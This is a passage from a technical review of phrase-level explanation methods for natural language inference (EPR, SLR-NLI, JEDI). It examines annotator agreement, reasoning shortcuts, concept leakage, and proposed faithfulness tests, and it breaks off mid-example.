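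### A smaller lead on MNLI

On MNLI, Wu and colleagues tested only the version of EPR with the best sentence accuracy, which they trained again on MNLI's sentence labels.

| System | Entailment | Contradiction | Unaligned, premise | Unaligned, hypothesis | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 85.15 | 73.44 | 73.18 | 46.31 | 69.52 |
| EPR | 61.76 | 52.09 | 64.32 | 37.57 | 53.93 |
| Sentence-label training | 55.47 | 51.72 | 64.32 | 37.57 | 52.27 |
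| Word-level natural logic | 50.33 | 32.00 | 49.78 | 0.00 | 33.03 |

Wu and colleagues describe these results as highly consistent with those on SNLI, and the systems do rank in the same order. But EPR leads sentence-label training by only 1.7 points, compared with 3.2 points on the same four measures for SNLI. The two systems are nearly equal on contradiction. EPR has a clearer advantage in sentence accuracy, at 79.65% against 75.15%.

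The MNLI evaluation also omits neutral pairs, which limits the result. In a neutral pair, the deciding phrase is often one that the hypothesis adds, such as "in the market". Finding such phrases is a large part of the purpose of a phrase-level explanation, and the evaluation doesn't cover it. Even in the remaining pairs, the annotators agreed with each other less about unaligned hypothesis phrases than about anything else.

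### SpanEx and its relation types

Ray Choudhury and colleagues used a much larger dataset, SpanEx, to test whether models depend on the span pairs people mark. It contains 7,071 sentence pairs, 3,865 from SNLI and 3,206 from FEVER. Three professional annotators marked every pair, after practising on 200 pairs from each dataset with two rounds of feedback.

The annotators marked spans at two levels. A high-level span is the longest run of words, short of the whole sentence, that has a meaning and some relation to a span in the other sentence. A low-level span is the shortest such run. For "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", the high-level pairs are "two women" with "two men" and "are running" with "are walking". The low-level pairs are "women" with "men" and "running" with "walking". The annotators could see a grammatical analysis of each sentence but didn't have to follow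 it.

SpanEx labels pairs with word relations instead of the three NLI labels, but most of its relations correspond to one of those labels. The last column below shows the phrase label that EPR's scheme would normally give a pair with each relation.

| SpanEx relation | Premise span | Hypothesis span | Phrase label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | two young children | two kids | entailment |
| Hypernym in the hypothesis | French dinner | dinner | entailment |
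| Hypernym in the premise | a couple | two married people | neutral |
| Antonym | one tan girl | a boy | contradiction |
| Dangler in the hypothesis | none | in the market | neutral |

The market example is from Wu and colleagues. A hypernym is a more general term, and a dangler is a span without a counterpart. SpanEx therefore distinguishes a hypothesis phrase that is more specific than its partner from one that has no partner, whereas EPR labels both neutral. To save the annotators work, a program labeled identical words as synonyms and everything left over as danglers.

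The table shows how often the annotators marked the same pairs. In an exact match, both spans in a pair have the same boundaries as the other annotator's corresponding spans. In a relaxed match, each span only has to share one word with the other annotator's corresponding span. The percentages, calculated from the published counts, are shares of all distinct pairs that anyone marked.

| Spans | Exact: one annotator only | Exact: all three | Relaxed: one annotator only | Relaxed: all three |
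|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, high-level | 52% | 24% | 11% | 65% |
| SNLI, low-level | 54% | 11% | 45% | 20% |
| FEVER, high-level | 47% | 33% | 17% | 68% |
| FEVER, low-level | 61% | 15% | 44% | 33% |

For high-level spans, much of the disagreement is about where a span begins and ends. When small boundary differences are ignored, all three annotators marked about two thirds of the pairs. This supports Wu and colleagues' decision to score words rather than whole phrases. For low-level spans, ignoring these differences raises agreement less, and nearly half of the pairs still come from a single annotator. Ray Choudhury and colleagues suggest that the annotators gave complementary reasons, so each had found part of a fuller explanation.

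When all three annotators marked exactly the same spans, they mostly chose the same relation. Fleiss' kappa was 0.85 for high-level and 0.86 for low-level spans in SNLI, and 0.71 and 0.92 in FEVER. These figures exclude most pairs, because at least one annotator missed them. The annotators also knew the sentence label, and the guidelines limited which relations they could choose for each label, which makes high agreement less surprising. For example, they could use the antonym relation only in contradictions, and an entailment could not contain a hypernym in the premise.

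The guidelines also required at least one antonym in every contradiction, and Ray Choudhury and colleagues sent back annotations that broke such rules for correction. Contradictions in SpanEx therefore contain contradictory span pairs by design, so this pattern isn't evidence that EPR's contradiction rule describes how people reason. But researchers could use SpanEx to test whether EPR attributes contradictions to the right phrases, with almost 40 times as many SNLI pairs as Wu and colleagues had.

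### Why the check on SLR-NLI is easier

SLR-NLI labels spans of the hypothesis without pairing them, so Stacey and colleagues could compare its labels with the highlights in e-SNLI. They used only highlights that form one unbroken run of words in the hypothesis. They evaluated every SLR-NLI span that contains a whole highlight, counting the span as correct if its label matched the sentence label.

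By this measure, SLR-NLI labels 84.75% of the spans correctly when it learns from sentence labels alone. A variant that also trains on the highlights reaches 88.29%. Hiding the combined spans in some training examples achieves most of this improvement without any highlights, reaching 87.91%.

The check behind these percentages is easier in several ways than the one behind EPR's F-scores, which are much lower. The surfboard hypothesis, for example, has nine overlapping spans. If the annotator highlighted "surfboard", the check covers only the three spans that contain it, all of which should be neutral. SLR-NLI could also label "a man" as neutral without affecting the result.

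The correct answer for a span is also always the sentence label. A model that gave every span the label it predicted for the whole sentence pair would therefore score about as high as its sentence accuracy, which is 90% for SLR-NLI. It would beat both published results without identifying which spans determine the label. Wu and colleagues' F-score would penalize such a model, because labelling every phrase as a contradiction lowers precision for contradiction and misses all the entailments.

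The check shows that SLR-NLI rarely misses the part of the hypothesis that people consider decisive. It covers the highlights of a test set with about 10,000 sentence pairs, so the result is much less likely to be due to chance than one from 100 pairs. Testing whether SLR-NLI also wrongly flags other parts of the sentence would require labels for the remaining spans.

### Phrase labels as input to written explanations

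Wu and colleagues also tested their phrase labels indirectly. If the labels contain the right information, they should help another model write explanations like those in e-SNLI. They gave the premise and hypothesis to T5-small, a language model with 60 million parameters, and had it write a one-sentence explanation. They also encoded each of EPR's phrase pairs, together with its label, as a vector that T5 could attend to as it generated each word.

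They measured the results with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that counts how many runs of one to four words in the generated sentence also occur in human reference sentences, and is lowered if the sentence is too short. With two references per example, T5 scored 27.75 alone, 29.91 with EPR's output, and only 27.91 with the human highlights, even though that last version also received the correct sentence label.

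In one example, EPR labelled "some dogs" and "only one dog" as a contradiction. T5 gave this pair 61% of its attention over the phrase pairs and generated an ungrammatical but correct explanation, "Some dogs is more than one dog."

Wu and colleagues conclude that the phrase labels provide more valuable information than the highlights, but this is less certain than it appears from the scores. The e-SNLI explanations use the highlighted words, so the highlights should reveal part of the reference sentence. If they raise the score by only 0.16 points, the model probably used them poorly.

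A master's thesis by one of EPR's designers, *Explaining Natural Language Inference with Factual and Template Memory Networks* (Zhang, 2023), gives another reason for doubt. It compared the phrase labels with 300 common wordings, or templates, from the training explanations, such as "… cannot … same time" for contradictions. T5 received no phrases and could attend only to templates that matched the sentence label EPR had predicted.

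| Information added to T5 | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 27.75 |
| EPR's phrase pairs and labels | 29.14 |
| Templates | 29.22 |
| Both | 29.55 |

The templates helped as much as the phrase labels, so a predicted sentence label and some stock wording are enough to produce a gain of this size. Any accurate NLI model could supply the sentence label. When T5 already has the templates, the phrase labels still add about 0.3 points. On their own, they raised the score by 1.4 points here, compared with the 2.2 that Wu and colleagues reported.

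How the information is connected to T5 matters about as much as the information itself. When Zhang used the template step's output to select the phrase pairs, the score fell to 27.35, below that of T5 alone.

The generated sentence does not always follow the phrase labels either. In one of Zhang's examples, the premise describes several people in blue scrubs and one in a skirt and black blouse, and the hypothesis is that several people are naked. EPR paired "naked" with "in a skirt and black blouse" as a contradiction and left "in blue scrubs" unaligned. T5 paid most attention to that pair but generated "People cannot be naked and in scrubs at the same time." This is a better explanation than EPR's, since the hypothesis is about several people and only one wears the skirt. But T5 must have taken the conflict between "naked" and "scrubs" from the sentences themselves, because EPR hadn't identified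 it.

### When annotators give different reasons

All of these comparisons treat human annotations as the correct answer, yet people often give different reasons for the same label. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts written explanations into eight types, such as those that rely on the meanings of words, on information that the premise doesn't mention, or on knowledge of the world. Of 1,002 e-SNLI pairs with at least three explanations each, 613 had explanations of more than one type. Explanations varied most for entailment, where only 22% of the pairs had a single type, compared with 43% for contradiction and 52% for neutral.

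Annotators can highlight the same words for different reasons. In one pair from *LiTEx*, two annotators highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One explained that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody would wear a tank top in Alaska. A phrase label wouldn't show this difference either, since both annotators could mark the two garments as a contradiction. EPR could therefore agree with both annotators even though their reasoning differed.

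The opposite also happens, and it lowers the F-score. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same types to two sets of MNLI pairs whose annotators chose the label themselves and explained their choice. In one premise, an author began with some hunches and considered what evidence would support or contradict them. The hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. Several annotators labelled the pair neutral because nothing in the premise indicates whether the hunches were realistic. Another chose contradiction, reasoning that the author had given evidence for them. If they labelled phrases, the first group would leave "weren't realistic" unaligned, while the other annotator would match it with the words about evidence and label that alignment a contradiction. Averaging over annotators would count part of either answer as wrong.

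Hong and colleagues followed four annotators in each of two datasets, VariErr and LiveNLI. All four chose the same label for 44% of the sentence pairs in VariErr and 22% in LiveNLI. Even when they agreed on the label, two annotators gave the same type of reason only 76% of the time in VariErr and 62% in LiveNLI. Annotators also favored different types of reasons. One LiveNLI annotator relied on inferences from general knowledge in 54% of explanations, and another in 16%.

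Wu and colleagues' figure of 71 for human agreement comes from annotators who knew the correct label, which removed disagreements about the label itself, and who belonged to a single laboratory, where people are likely to share habits. Annotators who chose their own labels would probably agree less. If so, EPR might be closer to the limit of human agreement than the 11-point gap suggests, but that limit would also be a weaker standard of correctness.

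One response is to model each annotator separately. In *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) trained a classifier on VariErr that receives the annotator's identity along with the sentences, and a text generator that writes the explanation this person would give. Their best system scored 93.9 on predicting individual annotators' labels, compared with 70.5 for an earlier classifier without explanations. They attribute the gain to modelling explanations, but the classifier's weights stay fixed while its generator is trained, so it isn't clear how the explanations could have improved the labels. The generated explanations matched the annotators' own less well than the labels did, with an average similarity in meaning of 53 out of 100, ranging from 46 to 60 across annotators.

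Sarumi and colleagues work with explanations written as whole sentences, but their approach would also suit phrase labels. Wu and colleagues compare EPR with each of the three annotators and then average the scores. Publishing the three scores separately would show whether EPR consistently matches one annotator's reading of the sentences or disagrees with all three.

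## Whether phrase labels are the real reasons for a prediction

Suppose EPR labels the fishing pair a contradiction and marks "several men" and "one man" as the conflicting phrases. Human annotators would agree, which makes the explanation plausible. But a reader who takes it as the real reason for the prediction is relying on three separate claims:

- The sentence label follows from the phrase labels.
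- Each phrase label depends on its own phrases and not on the rest of the two sentences.
- The model reached each phrase label by comparing what the phrases mean, and not from a cue such as the word "sleeping".

A system's design can guarantee that the sentence label follows from the phrase labels, and sometimes that each phrase label depends only on its own phrases. No design guarantees that the system compares the phrases' meanings soundly, and nobody has shown that EPR, SLR-NLI or JEDI does so.

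### What the design guarantees

| System | The sentence label depends on | Each phrase label can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| EPR, local vectors | the phrase probabilities | the two phrases |
| EPR, global vectors | the phrase probabilities | both whole sentences |
| SLR-NLI | the span scores | the span and the whole premise |
| JEDI | the span labels and a classifier for the whole input | both whole sentences |

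EPR computes the sentence label only from the phrase probabilities. But the reader sees just the most probable label for each phrase pair, so the displayed labels occasionally imply a different sentence label from the one EPR predicts. SLR-NLI avoids this by applying a fixed threshold to every span.

In *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) study systems in which one network selects a small part of the input and another predicts the label from that selection alone. Text outside the selection can't contribute to the second network's prediction, a guarantee they call "certification of exclusion". Attention gives no such guarantee, since a word with a low weight can still affect the prediction.

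SLR-NLI offers a similar guarantee for each span. It masks the rest of the hypothesis, so the other words there can't affect the score for "carrying a surfboard". The guarantee means less for short hypotheses, where one of the combined spans can cover the whole sentence. EPR with local vectors goes further, because it gives a pair such as "a dog" and "an animal" the same label in every sentence pair, although context still affects which phrases it pairs.

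Yu and colleagues also show that a model with this guarantee can still end up with a poor explanation. In their example, the input has two sentences, A and B, and A is the better evidence. The table gives the payoff (the negative of the loss) for each combination of choices.

| | Predictor has learned from A | Predictor has learned from B |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks A | −1 | −10 |
| Selector picks B | −20 | −2 |

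If the selector starts training by picking B, the predictor learns from B and the payoff is −2. Both networks would do better with A, but they stay with B because the payoff falls to −10 or −20 if only one of them switches. EPR's contradiction rule can have a similar effect, since it trains the classifier mainly on whichever pair already looks most contradictory.

### Why sentence accuracy can't certify the phrase labels

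Take any sentence pair and call its correct label y. Now imagine a model that gives every phrase pair the label y, whatever the phrases are. EPR's three rules produce the following results:

- If y is entailment, every pair is an entailment, so the sentence label is entailment.
- If y is contradiction, at least one aligned pair is a contradiction, so the sentence label is contradiction. (EPR always aligns at least one pair when both sentences contain a phrase.)
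- If y is neutral, at least one pair is neutral and no aligned pair is a contradiction, so the sentence label is neutral.

This model gets every sentence label right, although its phrase labels carry no information about the phrases, so perfect sentence accuracy doesn't show that a model's phrase labels are informative. Wu and colleagues trained a similar model for comparison. Its classifier was trained to copy the sentence label onto every phrase pair, and it reached 85.76% sentence accuracy.

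Copying is only one of many ways to reach the correct sentence label with incorrect phrase labels. The fishing example has two aligned phrase pairs and one unaligned phrase, each with three possible labels, so there are 3³ = 27 ways to label them. Fifteen of these lead to a sentence label of contradiction, and only one of the fifteen matches Wu and colleagues' analysis.

The classifier's input determines whether a trained model can copy the sentence label. With global vectors, the input for each aligned pair contains information about both whole sentences, so the classifier can work out the sentence label and give it to every aligned pair. An unaligned phrase supplies information about only one sentence, but the shortcut still works if the classifier labels all unaligned phrases as entailments, because the three rules then produce the right sentence label.

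Local vectors largely block the shortcut. They make the input for "pull in a fishing net" and "holding the net" the same in every sentence pair, so the phrases must always get the same label. If the classifier labels them contradictory in the fishing pair, it will also do so where the correct sentence label is entailment, and that prediction will be wrong. The classifier can still infer the sentence label from a phrase that occurs in only one training example, or nearly always with the same sentence label.

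*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for any system that combines a neural network with fixed rules and learns only from the final answers. It calls the problem a reasoning shortcut and gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports "red light" in both cases makes every decision correctly, but its explanation is false whenever there is only a pedestrian. The error becomes dangerous if the rules change so that the car may proceed in an emergency as long as no pedestrian is present. The car could then drive towards a pedestrian because the network reports only a red light.

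*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. If the digits in two images must add up to 3, a network that reads every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1 still satisfies the rule. EPR's contradiction rule also has a symmetry, because it gives the same answer whichever aligned pair contains the contradiction.

According to Marconato and colleagues, four things determine whether a model can avoid such shortcuts: the rules, the range of the training data, the functions the network can learn, and the loss. Local vectors help by restricting what the network can learn, but EPR's loss encourages shortcuts. Suppose the classifier gives its chosen label a probability of 0.98 and each of the others 0.01. With the correct phrase labels for the fishing pair, the probability of contradiction is 82% and the loss is 0.20. If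 the classifier labels all three phrase pairs as contradictions, the probability rises to 99% and the loss falls to 0.01. This happens because the entailment score is a geometric mean, which stays fairly high when two of the three pairs are entailments.

### What happens when EPR can use the whole sentence

Wu and colleagues trained EPR with local vectors, with global vectors, and with both. They also replaced its rules with a geometric mean for all three labels, so that each phrase pair contributes equally to the sentence label. They did not fine-tune the language model in any of these versions. The last column averages the F-scores for entailment, contradiction and neutral, excluding the two scores for unaligned phrases, which are the same in every row.

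| Vectors | Sentence label computed by | Sentence accuracy | Mean F | Mean F, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | EPR's rules | 76.33 | 58.98 | 55.5 |
| Global | EPR's rules | 84.03 | 54.15 | 47.4 |
| Both | EPR's rules | 84.53 | 56.04 | 50.6 |
| Local | averaging | 79.61 | 55.81 | 50.2 |
| Global | averaging | 83.82 | 47.62 | 36.6 |
| Both | averaging | 84.96 | 49.77 | 40.2 |

Changing from local to global vectors raises accuracy by almost eight points and lowers agreement with the annotators by about five. Wu and colleagues argue that global vectors let the model "bypass meaningful reasoning". The F-scores can't confirm this directly because they measure only agreement with the annotators, but a model that copies the sentence label onto its phrases would show this pattern.

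Averaging almost forces the classifier to copy the sentence label onto most phrase pairs. Suppose it labels the fishing phrases correctly, again giving 0.98 to the right label and 0.01 to each of the others. The geometric mean over all three pairs is 0.21 for entailment, 0.05 for contradiction and 0.01 for neutral, so the model predicts entailment when the correct sentence label is contradiction. To predict contradiction, the classifier has to find it in most of the pairs, including those that agree. Wu and colleagues compare the result to an ensemble, in which several predictors of the sentence label vote.

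Averaging with both kinds of vector achieves the highest accuracy in the table and one of the lowest F-scores. Its lead over EPR's rules is only 0.43 points, and Wu and colleagues ran it once, so it may not be more accurate. Its ten-point loss on the three labels is much too large to be due to chance. Someone choosing by accuracy would have no reason to avoid the system with the worse explanations.

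The experiment with random pairs supports the same conclusion, since accuracy with global vectors alone was still 82%. However, Wu and colleagues retrained the model on the random pairs, so this result shows only what such a classifier can learn to do, which may differ from what the ordinary version of EPR does.

EPR's phrase labels get higher F-scores when its sentence label is right, and Wu and colleagues take this as support for their rules. The most accurate version scores 58.68 when the sentence label is right and 37.58 when it is wrong. The fine-tuned version with local vectors scores 65.71 and 40.74. This correlation suggests that the rules are related to how annotators label phrases.

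The correlation between correct phrase labels and correct sentence labels doesn't show which the model predicted first. If a model predicted the sentence label from the whole input and copied it onto the phrases, its phrase labels would also be better when that prediction was right. For a correct entailment, most of the copied labels would be correct, while missing a contradiction automatically lowers the phrase-label score. The scores for wrong predictions also come from only about 12 sentence pairs for the most accurate version and 25 for the local one.

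### SLR-NLI and JEDI

Stacey and colleagues criticise EPR for giving its phrase classifier information about the entire premise and hypothesis, which is true of the versions with global vectors but not of the local ones. They write that each span decision in their own system, SLR-NLI, is "no more interpretable than a standard neural network". A reader can be sure that "carrying a surfboard" made the sentence label neutral, but can't tell why the detector gave that span a high score.

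On HANS, a test in which word overlap is misleading, SLR-NLI-eSNLI scored 50.00% and an ordinary BERT scored 50.27% after training on 1,000 SNLI examples. Guessing would score 50%. Judging spans separately gave no protection here, which is understandable. If the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor", every word in the span "paid the actor" appears in the premise, as does every word in the full hypothesis. Both models had little training data, so the result is weak evidence about a fully trained SLR-NLI.

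JEDI gives up part of the guarantee that the sentence label follows from the span labels. A classifier predicts a label from the whole input before JEDI extracts any spans. If that label is neutral, JEDI stops and returns neutral. If it is entailment or contradiction, JEDI returns it only if at least one span has the same label, and otherwise returns neutral. The spans can therefore change the classifier's label to neutral, but they can't change entailment to contradiction or the reverse.

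Popovič and Färber measured what the classifier and the spans contribute, using the larger DeBERTa model.

| Version | ANLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| JEDI | 65.6% | 76.9% |
| Spans without the whole-input classifier | 59.7% | 73.3% |
| Whole-input classifier without the spans | 68.2% | 80.1% |
| Plain DeBERTa | 68.1% | 79.1% |

Removing JEDI's whole-input classifier lowers accuracy on ANLI by almost six points, so much of the system's accuracy comes from a prediction that its explanation leaves out. Removing the spans raises accuracy by 2.6 points.

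Popovič and Färber call JEDI "faithfully interpretable" in the sense that a reader can trace every prediction to a specific span. Each entailment or contradiction prediction required a span with the matching label, but that span alone may not have been enough. Most neutral predictions may have no such span, because JEDI can stop before searching for one.

Even without the whole-input classifier, the span labels depend on the rest of the text, because JEDI computes each one from the span's vector and a vector that summarises the entire input. The model could therefore get the sentence label from the summary and assign it to a span without relying on what the span says. JEDI's training discourages the simplest form of this, copying the sentence label to every span, because in an entailment only the highlighted spans should be labelled entailment and all the others neutral. EPR lacks this safeguard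 because it learns without phrase labels.

### Modules that don't do what their names say

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) reports the same problem in systems that answer questions by running a small program. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against two photographs, the program finds the dogs, filters out the black ones, counts both groups and compares the counts. Each step is a neural module with a name such as "find" or "filter". As with EPR's phrase labels, the structure is fixed and the modules learn from the final answer.

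In one case the system correctly answered that not all the dogs were black, but its "find" module had missed one of the dogs. The module was doing part of the filtering meant for the "filter" module, so a reader who relied on the name "find" would have misunderstood how the system reached its answer.

To measure how common this is, Subramanian and colleagues marked the correct output of every module in 536 examples and computed an F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1. The best possible score here was 0.89 because the program that proposes image regions misses some objects.

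| Version | Answer accuracy | Module F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting module with access to image features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting module that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Counting module that also allows for overlapping regions | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with context removed from the words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with context removed and modules pretrained | 68.7% | 0.47 |

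The modules in the most accurate version perform their individual tasks by far the worst. Its counting module received the image features and could find and filter objects by itself, so training did little to make the other modules learn their tasks. JEDI's whole-input classifier is a similar bypass. When Subramanian and colleagues added a module that could extract an answer directly to a text version of the system, its question-answering F1 score rose from 60.8 to 63.5, but the other modules' outputs moved further from the correct ones.

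Removing context from the words serves the same purpose as local vectors in EPR. In one example, the "find" module failed to locate the llamas in a picture, presumably because the vector for "llamas" also carried information from the nearby word "eating" and none of the llamas were eating. The module found the llamas once the researchers blanked out the other words.

Subramanian and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between a module's output and what people expect from its name. Jacovi and Goldberg would normally count agreement with people as plausibility. But the model's answer already depends on the modules, so the open question is whether their outputs mean what their names suggest, which human annotation can help determine. For the same reason, Wu and colleagues' F-scores are more relevant to EPR than they would be to a text generator that comments on another model's decision.

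Accuracy on unfamiliar data is not a reliable test of faithfulness either. On the photographs, the version with the least faithful modules tended to generalise best to new kinds of program. But on text, supervising the modules' outputs raised performance on unseen operations from 32.3 to 78.3.

### Leakage in concept-bottleneck models

Most research on this problem concerns concept-bottleneck models, which first predict properties that people can name, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then predict the species from them. Unlike EPR, these models usually learn from examples in which the properties are labelled. Even so, a predicted property often carries information about the answer beyond the property itself, which researchers call leakage.

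Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute this to training, which requires the component for "black wings" to contain that property but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. In the worst case, it could encode the entire picture. They add a loss that penalises any information in a component beyond its concept. Other researchers pass on a definite yes or no instead of a continuous score.

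*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a measure of leakage that could also apply to a phrase pair that recurs in many sentence pairs:

leakage = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y))

Here c is the correct label of the concept, ĉ is the predicted label and y is the final answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer. Suppose "pull in a fishing net" always entails "holding the net". The correct phrase label is then the same for every sentence pair, so it gives no information about the sentence label and I(c; y) is 0. Leakage is 1 for a classifier that copies the sentence label onto this phrase pair, because I(ĉ; y) = H(y), and 0 for a classifier that always labels the phrase pair an entailment.

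EPR is partly protected from leakage because its final step uses fixed formulas. In many bottleneck models, the final step is a trained network, which can learn to use information hidden in the continuous concept scores. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for this by shuffling the concept labels among the training examples and retraining. The concepts then carry no information about the picture, so a model that really predicts through them should do no better than chance. An earlier model, LF-CBM, leaks strongly because its last layer picks up information about the answer from the concept scores, while the paper's own model shows no sign of leakage.

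EPR has no phrase labels to shuffle, but pairing its phrases at random is a rough equivalent. With random pairs and global vectors, it still reaches 82% accuracy, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. This is strong evidence that information about the sentence label reaches the output even without the right pairs. Fixed formulas can't prevent this, because the classifier's input contains both sentences.

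But leakage and wrong labels are different faults. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows that a model can predict its concepts unfaithfully without leaking, and that a final layer can use leaked information even when the concepts are faithful. Similarly, EPR with local vectors could mislabel "looking" and "admiring" every time without using information from the rest of the sentence.

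*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against removing leakage, because the available concepts are almost never enough to determine the answer and a model without leakage therefore has to be inaccurate. In a bird-recognition test with only 22 concepts, a leak-free model was right 47.6% of the time, while a model with 500 extra unlabelled numbers beside the concepts was right 73.3% of the time. The second model also used the concepts in much the same way. Of the five inputs that mattered most for each species, the two models shared 4.3 on average, compared with 4.5 for two training runs of the leak-free model.

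The argument applies to NLI as well, since three phrase labels can't determine the sentence label when a word such as "not" precedes the phrases. It also supports JEDI's use of a whole-input classifier. With such a classifier, though, the reader sees only part of the reason for a prediction, as Espinosa Zarlenga accepts. The good behaviour also depended on training in which the researcher replaced the predicted concepts with the correct ones. Without this training, the overlap fell from 4.3 to 2.0. EPR couldn't use it, because it requires correct phrase labels.

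### Swapping a phrase

The most direct way to test whether a label depends on its own phrases is to change a different phrase. In the fishing pair, we could replace "one man" with "some men", which would change the correct sentence label from contradiction to entailment. The table gives the contradiction probabilities of two imaginary models before and after the swap.

| Phrase pair | Labels based on own phrases | Labels copied from the sentence |
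|---|---|---|
| several men / one man, then some men | 0.90 → 0.05 | 0.90 → 0.05 |
| pull in a fishing net / holding the net | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.85 → 0.05 |

Both models predict both sentence labels correctly, so only their labels for the unchanged second phrase pair distinguish them. Swaps that reverse the sentence label are the most informative, because phrase labels copied from it should then all change together.

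Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran tests of this kind on concept-bottleneck models in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024). They altered parts of the input that were irrelevant to a concept and measured how much the concept's prediction changed. In separate tests, they searched for the most disruptive change, compared real examples that share the concept, and masked the region that belonged to a different concept. Many models in practical use failed, some on data that gave them no incentive to use irrelevant features. A phrase-level model could therefore fail even if its training data had no annotation artefacts.

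No published study appears to have run the phrase swap on EPR, SLR-NLI or JEDI. In some cases the result is certain in advance. EPR with local vectors must pass if the researcher holds the pairing fixed, which is necessary because a new phrase changes the global vectors that EPR uses for pairing. SLR-NLI must pass when the swap is in the hypothesis but outside the span. The test would be informative for EPR with global vectors, for JEDI, and for SLR-NLI when the swap is in the premise.

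Changing one phrase can correctly change the label of another. If the hypothesis is "A woman is reading" and the premise describes a woman reading and a man cooking, changing "a woman" to "a man" should change the label for "is reading", because that label now depends on what the man is doing. The test therefore needs sentences whose phrases don't depend on each other in this way.

### Overwriting a phrase label

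Another test is to overwrite a phrase label and see whether the sentence label changes. Researchers call this an intervention and use it widely on concept-bottleneck models. Espinosa Zarlenga found that supplying correct concepts improved some leaky models but barely helped others.

If we set the pair "several men" and "one man" to certain entailment in EPR and keep the other probabilities from the earlier fishing example, the probability that the sentence is entailed rises from 26% to 82%. This follows from EPR's formulas, which make the sentence label depend on the phrase labels. The change doesn't test where the phrase labels came from, since EPR would respond just as well with copied labels.

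The test is more revealing for the other two systems. In the surfboard example, SLR-NLI's explanation shows only "carrying a surfboard". If we set that span's neutral score to 0, the sentence label stays neutral, because "walks out of the water carrying a surfboard" still has a neutral score of 0.88. The displayed span was enough for the prediction but not necessary. To change the label, we would have to overwrite the score of every neutral span that mentions the surfboard.

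Suppose JEDI's whole-input classifier predicts contradiction and one span is also labeled contradiction. If we change the span's label to entailment, the two no longer agree and JEDI returns neutral, although the span rules alone would give entailment. If the classifier had predicted neutral, changing the span labels would have no effect. These outcomes follow from the published rules, but none of the papers on the three systems reports an intervention experiment.

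A more useful intervention would replace EPR's phrase labels with human annotators' labels and count how many sentence labels become correct. This would test whether the rules work when the phrase labels are right. Wu and colleagues' 100 annotated pairs would be enough for a first attempt, although their annotators knew the sentence labels and may have chosen phrase labels to fit them.

To test whether the classifier compares the meanings of two phrases, we would have to vary the phrases themselves. Overwriting a label or changing another phrase cannot establish this. If the classifier has learned that "sleeping" signals a contradiction, it might give that label to "is sleeping" paired with "is sleeping", even though the phrases are identical. Replacing "several men" with "two men" should preserve the conflict with "one man", while replacing it with "a man" should remove it. With local vectors,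 this test requires only the phrase classifier and a list of phrase pairs, but no such results appear to have been published for EPR.

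## Sentence pairs that phrase labels cannot explain

Some sentence pairs would get the wrong sentence label even if every phrase label were correct, because the right one depends on how the phrases fit together.

### Correct phrase labels, wrong sentence label

The table applies EPR's rules to phrase labels that a careful reader might choose. The first two pairs come from HANS, a test by McCoy and colleagues in which the words shared by the two sentences are misleading. The other two pairs are invented.

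| Premise | Hypothesis | Phrase labels | Computed label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor | all entailment | entailment | not entailment |
| If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept | all entailment | entailment | not entailment |
| Two boys and three girls are playing | Five children are playing | "three girls" doesn't entail "five children" | contradiction or neutral | entailment |
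| The ladder didn't fit in the van because it was too long | The van was too long | all entailment | entailment | not entailment |

In the first pair, every phrase in the hypothesis has a match, but the two people have swapped roles. Deciding that "was paid" doesn't entail "paid" wouldn't solve the problem, because "The actor paid the doctor" contains the same three phrases and does follow from the premise. If EPR pairs each phrase with its match and uses only local vectors, it must give both hypotheses the same sentence label, so it gets at least one of them wrong. Global vectors could tell the two apart, but to get both sentence labels right, EPR would then have to label a matching pair such as "the doctor" and "the doctor" as neutral or contradictory, which would make its explanation false.

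The second pair fails because EPR discards "if" as a word without content. The third fails because EPR gives each phrase at most one partner, and neither "two boys" nor "three girls" alone supports "five children". FGLR has the same difficulty, as in the example of the album's release date and chart position. Stacey and colleagues found that FGLR did well on ANLI without combining evidence in this way, but they expect that other datasets may require it.

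The fourth pair depends on what "it" refers to. Readers know that a long ladder may not fit in a van, so they take "it" to be the ladder. "The ladder was too long" would match the premise just as well phrase by phrase, and it does follow from the premise. On WNLI, a set of pronoun puzzles, an ordinary DeBERTa-base scored 59.6% when it read the whole premise and 74.6% when it judged facts that GPT-3.5-turbo had generated from the premise, one fact at a time. The score probably rose because GPT-3.5-turbo replaces pronouns with nouns when it writes self-contained facts. If so, the hardest step, working out what the pronoun refers to, happens before any facts are labelled, and the explanation doesn't show it.

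SLR-NLI compares each span with the whole premise, so it can handle more of these pairs. It could correctly mark "paid the actor" as unsupported when the premise has the actor doing the paying. It still fails on some longer sentences:

- Premise: "In the hall on Monday, the doctor paid the lawyer and the nurse paid the actor."
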